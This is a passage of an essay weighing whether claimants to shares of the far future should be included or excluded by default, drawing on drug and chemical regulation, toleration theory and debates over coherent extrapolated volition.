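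Asbestos should have been an easy case, because it causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The EPA started work on it in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a rule banning nearly all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved in the future were discounted. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

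In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic, but the agency had compared a ban only with no further regulation and had not worked out what warning labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve. The court held that the EPA had to show that no milder measure would be enough, and that a ban carried a heavier burden than any other option. The judges also criticised the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The agency had also declined to weigh the harm from substitutes, some of which cause cancer.

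The agency might have won with a better analysis, so the burden of proof doesn't fully explain this defeat. But the agency had already spent ten years on the rule. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2011) says the EPA responded by re-examining the rules it was preparing for several other substances. The Fifth Circuit later clarified that the ban stood only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the agency issued the ban. Rothschild says people long regarded the Act as a dead letter.

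In 2006 the European Union took another route with REACH, a regulation whose slogan is "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply information about its hazards, with more tests for larger quantities. This applies to old chemicals as well as new ones. But registration does not establish that a substance is safe, and authorities who want to restrict an ordinary registered substance still have to show that its risk is unacceptable. Companies have to justify each continued use only for certain very dangerous substances.

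In 2016 Congress dropped the "least burdensome" requirement from the American law. It also told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and to make a finding on each new chemical before anyone manufactures it. Previously a company could go ahead if the agency did not object in time, much as drug companies could before 1962. In 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos companies were still importing.

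| Rule | Who must supply most of the evidence | What happens if it settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Manufacturer | Sale goes ahead unless officials refuse in time |
| US drugs, 1962 | Manufacturer | No sale |
| US existing chemicals, 1976 | Agency | Sale continues |
| US new chemicals, 2016 | Manufacturer | Restrictions until there is better evidence |
| US existing chemicals, 2016 | Agency, with wider powers to order tests | Sale continues |
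| EU ordinary chemicals, 2006 | Manufacturer | Sale continues once registered |
| EU chemicals needing authorisation, 2006 | Manufacturer | Use ends |

For most substances, REACH reverses only the burden of production, though people often cite it as a reversal of the burden of proof. Only the 1962 drug law and the European authorisation rule are close models for a full presumption of exclusion.

### Fewer drugs, but which ones?

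Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the 1962 amendments. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year (drugs containing a single, previously unmarketed chemical) from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Something other than the amendments might have caused this, so Peltzman modelled how many new drugs companies would want to introduce, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. Fitted to the years from 1948 to 1962, the model explained about 80 per cent of the variation, including a steep fall just before the amendments passed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

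Fewer drugs could still be an improvement if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman tested this by looking at demand. If companies were fooling doctors before 1962, doctors should have prescribed less of a new drug after trying it, and the size of that fall would show how much money patients had been wasting. He found that patients lost much more from the drugs that never appeared than they saved by avoiding this waste. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

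The study was controversial. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal, and the Cato Institute's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes policy experts' reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly". One worry is that thalidomide frightened companies and doctors just as the law changed, and a model fitted to 15 years of data can't separate the two effects. Peltzman's comparison with Britain helps, since thalidomide was a disaster there too. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. Thalidomide alone would not obviously produce that difference.

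Doctors may also be bad at learning from experience whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway. Peltzman reports that using experts' ratings of drugs instead did not change his conclusion. But his paper leaves out safety, which he dealt with in a longer study. The paper is therefore good evidence that the reversal reduced innovation, but much weaker evidence that it did more harm than good.

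The libertarian magazine *Reason* admired Peltzman's work. According to its *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the amendments halved the number of new drugs without reducing the proportion that were ineffective. For example, a law might cut the number of new drugs from 40 a year, 10 of them ineffective, to 16, 4 of them ineffective. Patients would avoid 6 ineffective drugs but lose 18 effective ones, the same result expected from blocking 24 of the 40 at random.

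That would be a serious warning for anyone designing an admission rule. The calculation for the thousand claimants assumed that investigators could clear half of the benign ones and hardly any of the abhorrent ones. If proving oneself benign mostly takes stamina and money, a presumption of exclusion could turn away both kinds of claimant in equal proportion, leaving the galaxies with fewer owners, each as likely to be a torturer as before.

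Some later evidence about delay is consistent with Peltzman's findings. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators still required proof, but they got the evidence and reviewed it faster.

### How many bad drugs to let through

A regulator that requires proof must still decide how much. The usual standard in drug trials allows a drug with no benefit a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. This false-approval rate is the proportion of useless drugs that pass, which is different from the proportion of approved drugs that are useless. Should this rate be the same for every disease?

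Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what chance of approving an ineffective drug would do the least total harm for each of 25 deadly diseases. For pancreatic cancer it is between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the usual standard of 2.5 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it is between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard is too lenient.

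An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), sets out the method in detail. It considers a trial that gives half the patients the drug and half a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and the two possibilities are equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug harms future patients through side effects, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. The trial can also harm people, because its patients may be taking a useless drug with side effects, and each extra patient delays a good drug for everyone else.

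The analysis estimates these harms using American data from 2010. A disease's severity is the number of deaths it causes plus the years people live with disability because of it (weighted by how bad the disability is), divided by the number of people who have it or died of it. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07. A computer can then find the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

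| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.64% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.05% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.25% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.22% |

There are two reasons why the rate rises with severity. Let *r* be the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. It is about 10 for pancreatic cancer (0.71 divided by 0.07) and about 0.7 for prostate cancer. Let *d* be the average score of a good drug in the trial, measured in standard errors, where a useless drug scores zero on average. The best pass mark is

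*d*/2 − ln(*r*)/*d*.

If the two errors are equally bad, *r* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the pass mark is halfway between the average scores of useless and good drugs. When rejecting a good drug is worse, the pass mark falls, so more drugs of both kinds get through. That is the first reason. The second is that a deadly disease makes delay expensive, which favours a smaller trial, and a smaller trial is worse at telling good drugs from useless ones. (Pancreatic cancer is also rare, so there are fewer future patients to justify a large trial.)

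The two reasons reinforce each other. If researchers tested a pancreatic cancer drug in a trial as large as the one for prostate cancer, the formula would give a false-approval rate of about 5 per cent. If they used the small trial but the errors were only as unequal as for prostate cancer, the rate would be about 6 per cent. With both the small trial and the more unequal errors, the rate is 28 per cent.

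Because a dying patient has little to lose, wrongly approving a drug for pancreatic cancer is only about a tenth as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In the terms used for galaxies, the cost ratio is about 0.1. Under the threshold rule, a regulator should therefore approve such a drug even if it is 90 per cent likely to be useless.

The exact figures depend on some crude assumptions, such as that every drug has the same side effects, and they are very sensitive to the base rate. If 60 per cent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50, the best false-approval rate would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. But the general result is persuasive. How much proof to ask of an applicant depends on what happens to people who go without the drug.

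For claimants, the equivalent of severity is how badly off they would be without a share. A group whose only home is about to become uninhabitable is like the patient with pancreatic cancer, while a group that wants a second galaxy for more shrines is like a patient with a mild complaint. Greater need would be a reason to ask a group for less proof if the group also bore the risk, as a patient bears the risk of a drug's side effects. But if the sect gets a galaxy, the sect benefits and the heretics suffer, so the sect's desperation is no reason for the heretics to accept the risk. Asbestos is a better comparison, because its makers took the profits and other people breathed the dust.

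### Do the reasons carry over?

Companies expect to profit from their products, can pass the cost of testing on to customers, and know the most about what they sell, so it is reasonable to make them pay to find out whether their products are dangerous. A rich, established claimant is in a similar position, but the new group may own nothing valuable until it has a galaxy.

Drug law suggests what could happen to such applicants. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation was a major reason drug development became more expensive and risky, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. If the same happened when galaxies were allocated, value systems with rich supporters would inherit most of the future, whether or not they were better. The body could prevent this by paying for the investigation and recovering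 the cost from successful claimants. Claimants' ability to pay is therefore a reason to charge them for the evidence, but a poor reason to decide against them when the evidence is inconclusive.

A second reason for the reversal is that some harms are slow and spread over many people. The judges in the asbestos case noted that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the end of the period the EPA had studied. If objectors must prove harm, they may have to wait until thousands of people are ill, and even then any one illness is hard to trace to its cause. Nobody in particular has much incentive to collect the evidence.

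This applies even more strongly to galaxies. Evidence from victims who are very far away, or who cannot complain, might never reach anyone who could use it. But slow harms also make it harder for the applicant to prove safety. A three-year trial can't show what a drug does after thirty years, and a century of good behaviour is weak evidence about the next million years. Slow harms therefore justify caution, but not a standard that no benign claimant could meet.

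Drug companies can start small. The 1962 amendments let officials require laboratory and animal tests before human trials, and the Congressional Research Service (2012) describes three phases of human trials, each with more subjects than the last. By the time millions of people take a drug, thousands have usually taken it already. A body could similarly give the new group a moon first, then a solar system, then a galaxy.

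These trials would be less informative than drug trials. A drug does roughly the same thing in the thousandth patient as in the millionth, but the sect could behave well until it had the galaxy and then change. Officials also approve a drug only for the uses on its label, while the owner of a galaxy could do almost anything with it. Small trials would be most informative about claimants who don't understand their own effects. If the new group honestly wonders whether its patterns of light can suffer, testing a few machines on one moon might be enough to find out.

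Finding subjects would also be a problem. The 1962 amendments generally require researchers to tell patients that a drug is experimental and to get their consent. To test whether the sect would torment heretics, the body would have to put some heretics in the sect's power, and they probably wouldn't consent.

The last reason is that a refusal need not be final. Under the 1962 amendments, officials must revoke a refusal whenever the facts require it, so a company with a good drug can run a better study and reapply. Wrongful exclusion then only delays the drug. That delay can be fatal for patients, which is why Montazerhodjat and Lo count it as a harm. But for a claimant that expects to keep a galaxy for a billion years, a thousand years gathering better evidence would be only a millionth of that time.

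This is probably the best of the four reasons for carrying the drug model over to galaxies, because it makes a wrongful exclusion much less bad and so raises the cost ratio. But it applies only if the body keeps the share in reserve and better evidence can be obtained. A group that returns with perfect evidence gains nothing if someone else has taken the galaxy. And if no instrument could ever detect suffering in patterns of light, the refusal of the new group would be permanent, even if the charter called it temporary.

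### Precaution on both sides

Defenders of a reversed burden often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The declaration does not specify who has to prove what. The Wingspread Statement, written by scientists and activists in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

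The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Strict testing of medicines protects people from dangerous drugs, but it also leaves some of them to die while they wait for good ones. If any serious risk is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. He thinks people fail to notice this because they concentrate on one risk and overlook the others. In the asbestos case, for example, the EPA was so concerned about asbestos that it refused to consider whether the ban would lead people to use other materials that cause cancer.

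Refusing the new group a galaxy has risks too. The group might have filled the galaxy with good lives, and it might respond to the refusal by taking a galaxy by force. "Better safe than sorry" therefore doesn't by itself justify a presumption of exclusion, because it isn't clear which choice is safer.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) that the principle is sensible if people use it only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes from the other options. He takes these conditions from John Rawls and adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that people can't justify anything by inventing a catastrophe. When all these conditions hold, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least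 bad.

A body considering the new group might well lack reliable probabilities, and a galaxy of torture is an outcome nobody should accept. The condition about gains is harder to meet. People with common-sense values might be content with the Milky Way and care little about one more distant galaxy. Total utilitarians would care a great deal, because to them a second galaxy of happy lives is as valuable as the first. The principle also requires the worst outcome of the cautious option to be tolerable. Exclusion may meet this requirement if the group keeps a decent home, but not if it has nowhere to live. So Gardiner's reply can support a presumption of exclusion only if excluded claimants are guaranteed enough to live on, and it will not persuade people who think every empty galaxy is a disaster.

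Daniel Steel defends a different version in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires a precaution to be proportional, which partly means consistent, in that the version of the principle used to justify the precaution must not also count against it. Suppose the body's rule is to prevent anything with a realistic chance of causing mass torture. That rule counts against giving the sect a galaxy, but it counts against refusing only if refusal also has a realistic chance of causing mass torture, for example by starting a war that the sect would win. The rule avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes because it specifies how bad a harm must be and how strong the evidence for it must be.

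Steel's version gives a clear answer in cases like the sect's unless the loss of good lives that never begin is a harm of the same kind. If it is, refusing a benign group a galaxy could itself be a catastrophe, and his test would block the refusal as well.

Steel also asks for efficiency, which means choosing the less burdensome of two precautions that would both work. This resembles the "least burdensome" requirement that defeated the asbestos ban. Efficiency is a reasonable aim, since a body should not exclude the new group if an inspector on each moon would be enough. But the EPA lost partly because it had to prove that every milder measure would fail. If the body had to prove the same about every possible way of supervising a claimant, it could rarely exclude anyone, even under a charter that officially presumed exclusion.

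## Arguments for including by default

Several arguments support presuming inclusion without relying on the comparison with criminal trials. Liberal philosophers have long held that people should be free to live by values their neighbours detest, and that anyone who wants to stop them must justify doing so. Other arguments are based on how often people have condemned harmless neighbours, or on the need to divide the future in a way that rivals will accept without fighting.

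### Toleration

The argument from toleration has two premises:

1. Anyone who wants to restrict some people's liberty, or to treat them worse than others, has to justify doing so.
2. Refusing a claimant a share restricts its liberty or treats it worse than others.

If both are true, a body dividing galaxies has to admit a claimant unless someone can justify keeping it out.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defends the first premise by listing cases where people already agree about the burden of proof. Someone who accuses another person of murder has to prove it, and someone who claims that the siege of Troy happened has to give evidence before doubters have to reply. In practical matters, he thinks, the burden lies with "those who are against liberty". He adds a second presumption in favour of impartiality, under which the law should treat everyone alike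 unless there is a positive reason not to. Opponents of women's equality have both presumptions against them, and Mill thinks they should lose if their proof leaves any doubt.

The presumption of impartiality helps defend the second premise. If everyone already owns the galaxies jointly, refusing a group a galaxy may not restrict its liberty, but giving galaxies to some groups and not others still treats them differently. A defender of exclusion can reply that requiring every claimant to prove itself benign treats them all alike. That is correct if the body applies the rule to everyone. But the people who write the charter will probably regard their own values as obviously benign and ask only strangers for proof, and Mill's complaint would then be justified.

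It is less obvious that people who would deny liberty to others should have it themselves. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, accepts that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it. But he thinks tolerant people should restrict the sect's freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. They should act justly even towards people who have no right to complain. Rawls also forbids restricting some people's liberty merely to produce more liberty for others. If a share in the future is a matter of liberty, he would therefore not let a body choose its default by adding up the errors of wrongful inclusion and wrongful exclusion.

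Mill and Rawls would both include by default, but they would require different standards of proof for exclusion. Under Mill's standard, the newly formed group would get a galaxy despite its 25 per cent chance of being abhorrent. Rawls's standard requires a good enough reason to believe there is a danger, and a one in four chance of a danger this grave probably meets it. Mill was writing about women who wanted to vote and enter professions, however, and he might have required less proof to refuse a group a galaxy.

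Karl Popper's view is harder to interpret. In a footnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he claims a right to suppress intolerant movements, by force if necessary, because they may refuse to argue and may teach their followers to use "fists or pistols" instead. Victoria University of Wellington's *What Karl Popper can teach modern New Zealanders* (2019) concludes that he objected to attempts to shut down debate, not to intolerant ideas. But in the same passage, which Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* quotes, Popper also places any movement that preaches intolerance outside the law. Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* fairly calls the footnote "less clear than it could be". On the milder reading, Popper would tolerate the sect as long as its members were willing to debate the torment of heretics, but on the stricter one he would stop tolerating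 it if they preached that torment at all.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has had to apply ideas like these to real parties, because the constitution allows it to ban those that seek to undermine the democratic order. In January 2017 the court rejected a request to ban the NPD, a small far-right party that wanted a state for an ethnically defined people. The judges found the party's aims unconstitutional but refused the ban because there was no strong evidence that the party could achieve them. The court had been stricter in 1956, when it banned the Communist Party without requiring any prospect that the party would succeed.

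Later in 2017 Germany's parliament amended the constitution so that the court could cut off public funding to a party with such aims, even if it had no realistic chance of achieving them. In January 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years, but the party could still campaign. Giving a group a galaxy is more like funding it than letting it campaign, because the galaxy would give it the means to carry out its aims. The party's opponents had the burden of proof in both cases, but they had less to prove when they only wanted to withhold money.

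The main objection to the argument from toleration is that toleration depends on a shared authority that can still step in. The German judges could leave the NPD alone in 2017 because they could reconsider if it grew. Rawls assumes such an authority too when he says that citizens who know a just constitution is stable can leave intolerant people alone until they become dangerous. Popper, according to Victoria University of Wellington, saw politics as trying out ideas and dropping those that fail. None of this works if the sect has a galaxy to itself. Even from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, news of an atrocity would take about 2.5 million years to arrive, and the sect would have had that long to prepare its defences.

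Rawls's condition also protects only people outside the sect's share. A sect could create heretics in a distant galaxy and torment them there without threatening anyone outside, and the condition, taken literally, would not justify excluding it. The natural correction is to count the beings inside the share too. But they would have no courts to protect them, so the body would have to judge the danger to them before it gave the share away. Toleration is therefore a good reason to let the sect publish its creed and live among other people, but it supports giving the sect a galaxy only if somebody could take the galaxy back.

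### Fallibility

Another argument for including by default is that the judges may be wrong about which values are abhorrent. It has three premises:

1. Majorities have often been sure that harmless people were abhorrent.
2. The people who divide the galaxies could make the same mistake.
3. A group they wrongly exclude will find it hard to correct them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberal thinkers in seventeenth-century Europe already used this argument, defending toleration partly on the ground that people are fallible and should be modest about what they know. They also made mistakes about whom to tolerate. John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), refused to tolerate atheists because he thought that promises and oaths could not bind them. It was sensible to ask whether people could be trusted, but he was wrong about atheists.

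In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was over, but he thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted most of them and might have made them wonder whether abolition was a good idea. He expects that something about the far future would horrify people today, however good that future was. If he is right, people's horror at the new group is weak evidence that it is abhorrent.

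Mill thinks general agreement is good evidence only if people reached it after trying the alternatives. No society had tried equality between the sexes, so the near-universal opinion against it was based only on theory. By this test, revulsion at the new group's patterns of light counts for little, because nobody has lived alongside anything like them. People have tried persecuting heretics and know what it is like, so revulsion at the sect's plans counts for much more.

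The third premise is about what happens after a group is wrongly excluded. If moral progress often depends on protest by the people wronged, a group without a share would have less power to bring about that progress. It might also give up its values under pressure before anyone learned whether they were harmless. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890. That year its president announced a revelation against the practice, while the American government was pressing the church to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their agreement with everyone else is partly a result of coercion, so it is weak evidence about who was right.

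Excluding doubtful groups might also exclude the one with the best values. Forethought thinks that even a small minority with the right moral view might greatly improve the future by trading with everyone else, but the minority would need something to trade. Suppose one of the 950 benign claimants in the earlier example has the best values, and investigators are no better at recognising it than any other. Its chance of getting nothing is 2 per cent (19 out of 950) under a presumption of inclusion and 50 per cent (475 out of 950) under a presumption of exclusion. If the best values look alien to most people, the 50 per cent figure is probably too low.

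But judges can also make the opposite mistake. Mill says that many ages passed before any thinker dared to question slavery, and that the Greeks saw no conflict between owning slaves and considering themselves a free people. An assessor from ancient Athens would have cleared a group of slaveholders. Forethought says that people now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which seems like a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear. So an assessor who doubts her judgment also has to worry that groups she considers harmless are abhorrent.

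For example, suppose she estimates that a claimant has a 2 per cent chance of being abhorrent, but then allows a one in five chance that her judgment of such cases is worthless, which would leave her with only the base rate. If the base rate is 30 per cent, her estimate rises to 7.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30). If wrongly including an abhorrent group is 19 times as bad as wrongly excluding an acceptable one, the threshold for exclusion is 5 per cent, so she now rejects a group she would otherwise have admitted. If the base rate is only 1 per cent, her estimate falls to 1.8 per cent and she still admits the group. Humility moves her estimates towards the base rate, so it helps strange claimants only if abhorrent ones are rare.

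Defenders of the argument can reply that wrongful exclusions are harder to correct because the excluded group has so little power. But the victims of a wrongful inclusion would usually have even less. An excluded group could go on arguing its case from home, whereas a heretic in a galaxy given to a sect would have nobody to appeal to. The deciding body can also reverse a refusal later if it has kept the galaxy in reserve. Waiting therefore seems the better way to keep mistakes correctable.

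Mill's history is a reason not to rely too much on waiting. He observes that harmful institutions can survive long after public opinion would have stopped anyone from founding them, and that people who gained legal power through physical force have very rarely lost it until the other side became stronger. A body that had good reasons to keep the new group waiting might continue to do so after those reasons had disappeared. But if powerful people so rarely give up power, the sect would not give back its galaxy either.

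### A division that everyone can accept

People who disagree about which groups are benign might still agree on a rule for dividing the future. This suggests an argument for inclusion that doesn't require anyone to trust the sect or to doubt their own values:

1. To avoid a fight, a division needs the consent of rivals who could otherwise fight over it.
2. Rivals are more likely to consent to a rule that counts everyone than to one that counts only people whom somebody has approved.

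The best-known plan based on this idea is coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would carry out people's considered wishes, counting every living human. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers of such a system have done nothing to deserve a larger vote than anyone else, and he wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over its design.

Yudkowsky tests the rule with a thought experiment in which members of al-Qaeda are writing the program and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. An American could tell them to use American values, but they would tell him to use theirs if he were the one writing it. The two sides need advice that each could give the other without knowing which of them would write the program. Yudkowsky thinks the terrorists would like him to include only Muslims but, knowing he would never agree, would advise him to include everyone. The people in Rawls's theory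 are in a similar position, because they choose principles of justice without knowing their own moral convictions.

Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to find out. It also explains why the line should go around everyone now alive, a simple boundary that includes everyone who could protest at being left out. Small children and isolated tribes can't vote on anything, but they will live in the future that results, so leaving them out would be unfair and might anger their relatives. The dead and non-human animals don't count directly, though living people could decide to give weight to their wishes or welfare.

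These reasons mix fairness with bargaining power. One reason for not counting animals is that they can't object, but that has no bearing on how much their suffering matters. The same reason would exclude the beings that claimants create inside their shares, who most need protection.

An alternative is to count only a selected group, such as winners of the Nobel prizes in science. Its supporters say that recording the minds of billions of people might be impossible in practice, and that a long delay would give time for someone more careless to build a dangerous system first. A small group of similar people would also have fewer conflicting wishes and might be more civilised than average. Supporters think denying most people a vote at the start is a trivial wrong compared with everything at stake in the future.

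These reasons are weak. Being good at physics doesn't make people kind, and prizewinners come from a narrow range of backgrounds. A small group is also more likely to fall under the influence of one person or ideology. If the problem is the number of minds, a random sample would solve it and give everyone an equal chance of being included. When a correspondent suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare individual or group might have a better vision than humanity as a whole, he replied that programmers who define wisdom for themselves and then pick the wise are taking over the world by proxy. And if our best people aren't good enough as they are, the system will have to work out how they would improve, and it might as well do the same for everyone.

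A reader commenting on the Arbital page raises a more serious problem for the second premise. The commenter doubts that equal weight for everyone alive is a strong *Schelling point*, an option that people would settle on without discussion because it stands out. A rich woman could propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist could propose counting everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children could propose counting future generations. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the obvious rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who may be the people most able to obstruct the plan.

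The commenter is right about bargaining, and this weakens the case for inclusion. A peace settlement has to satisfy whoever is strong enough to break it, so it might include an abhorrent group with an army and leave out a benign group without one. Forethought describes a related danger, in which someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Cederborg's fanatics could exploit a bargain in a similar way. So the need for agreement is a reason to include powerful claimants, benign or not, but it is no reason to include the new group unless that group has powerful friends.

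Even if everyone should have a say, it doesn't follow that everyone should get their own galaxy. Coherent extrapolated volition acts only where people's considered wishes agree strongly enough, and Yudkowsky suggests that a firm preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The sect's wishes could therefore be counted and still have no effect, because nearly everyone else would oppose them. But if the sect had a galaxy, it could act without anyone else's agreement.

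Yudkowsky opposes a system that starts by giving each person their own wish. He argues that once the system has separated people, they can't change the rules together, so any mistake in the rules is permanent, whereas people who decide together can still choose to separate later. This supports giving everyone a say in how to divide the galaxies and not handing any out until they have decided.

He doesn't think the joint decision would necessarily be good. If most people turned out to be selfish even after long reflection, they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them. He would let someone switch the process off before it took effect, but he would not let the programmers edit the result. Arbital's later version, however, has a fallback that leaves out some people's wishes.

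### Claimants who want little

Many claimants could have nearly everything they want while taking very little from anyone else. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If a million groups each wanted 100 of them, they would together use at most 0.1 per cent of the galaxy's stars. Since nobody knows which moral view is right, Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to views this easily satisfied.

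Including a claimant may require others to give up even less if the same resources can serve two sets of values. For example, hedonists and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise. This doesn't always work, though. Two religions that want to use the same stars to worship different gods would have to divide them.

A small share also limits how much harm its owner can do. Suppose that wrongly giving a claimant a whole galaxy is 100 times as bad as wrongly excluding it. The body should then exclude any claimant with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being abhorrent. But suppose the claimant would be just as content with a thousandth of a galaxy. If the harm from wrongful inclusion shrinks in proportion and the harm from wrongful exclusion stays the same, wrongful inclusion becomes only a tenth as bad as wrongful exclusion, and the threshold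 rises to 91 per cent. The new group, with a 25 per cent chance of being abhorrent, would then get a small share but not a galaxy.

This result depends on measuring a wrongful exclusion by how disappointed the claimant would be. A total utilitarian would measure it by the good lives that never begin. A smaller share would contain fewer such lives too, so the ratio might not change. Even a thousandth of the Milky Way is 100 million stars, enough to hold far more victims than the number of people who have ever lived. Anyone who thinks that no benefit could justify torturing a few thousand people would want much stronger evidence than a 91 per cent threshold requires.

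Modest wants can still be harmful, and they can grow. The sect might be satisfied with a single planet, but only if it were full of heretics. Forethought expects that enormous wealth might lead people to care more about whatever they can never have enough of, so someone who would be happy with one star system today might want a thousand galaxies once he owned a few. People might therefore be easier to satisfy if they agreed on a division before they became so rich, but they would then know less about one another.

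## Arguments for excluding by default

The main worry about including doubtful claimants is that a few abhorrent ones could spoil the future for everyone else by causing harm, making threats, or holding on to a share that nobody can take back.

### A few fanatics

One argument compares the harm a few claimants could do with the good that all the others could do:

1. A small proportion of claimants want other beings to suffer terribly.
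2. The same resources can produce much more harm than good.
3. A future that includes everyone could therefore be worse than an empty one.

Cederborg's sect comes from a similar argument about one version of coherent extrapolated volition. That version uses an imaginary parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 for a single person torn between moral theories. Each human has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They must bargain as though a lottery would make one of them dictator if the talks failed. No lottery takes place, but the rule stops a bare majority from ignoring everyone else.

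*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* works out how the fanatics' delegates would bargain. They most want the maximum punishment for heretics, and voting for it under the rule seems to give them some chance of getting it. They would give up that chance only for something they preferred, such as the certainty of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates would accept the lesser punishment to avoid a small chance of the maximum. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The heretics' delegates would agree even to this if the AI could think of a far worse maximum punishment.

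Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to Arbital in 2023, and gave a simpler version. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent and an empty universe is worth 0, their expected value without a deal is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

They would be better off with an empty universe, so they would let the fanatics have every galaxy as long as the fanatics used them for something worthless rather than bad.

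More generally, suppose heaven is worth 1 and a proportion *f* of people would create a hell worth −*h*. Without a deal, the others' expected value is (1 − *f*) − *fh*, so they would give up at most *f*(1 + *h*) to avoid the lottery. The table shows this amount for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population.

| What the group would do if it won the lottery | Most that the others would give up |
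|---|---|
| Waste everything but hurt nobody | 1% of the future |
| Create a hell 10 times as bad as heaven is good | 11% |
| Create a hell 50 times as bad | 51% |
| Create a hell 100 times as bad | All of it |

A harmless group's influence can't exceed its share of the population, but a harmful group gains more influence the more harm it wants to do. The other groups would give up everything once *f* is above 1/(1 + *h*). This is the threshold rule for excluding a single claimant, where *f* is the probability that the claimant is abhorrent and *h* is the cost ratio.

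The calculation also applies to an actual division of the galaxies. If everyone gets an equal share and 1 per cent of the galaxies become hells, the total is again −0.01, at least for people who care what happens in other people's galaxies.

Both premises are open to doubt. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition) disputes that the wishes of dictators, ruthless chief executives and scammers would, after reflection, be worse than a random mammal's. That may be right, but the argument needs only one person in a hundred to be a fanatic, and a dictator who wants power differs from a sect that wants suffering. The figure of 100 is also a guess. Evolved animals can perhaps suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but people who design new minds might make happiness as intense as suffering. If hell were only as bad as heaven is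 good, the fanatics could extract at most 2 per cent of the future.

### Is the lottery to blame?

Defenders of inclusion can reply that the lottery causes the problem. Yudkowsky himself concluded that nobody should use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. If the galaxies instead stay empty when talks fail, the others get 0 without a deal, so the fanatics can't demand anything for sparing them a hell. Any group whose consent is necessary could still hold out for a better offer, but wanting to hurt people would no longer give it an advantage.

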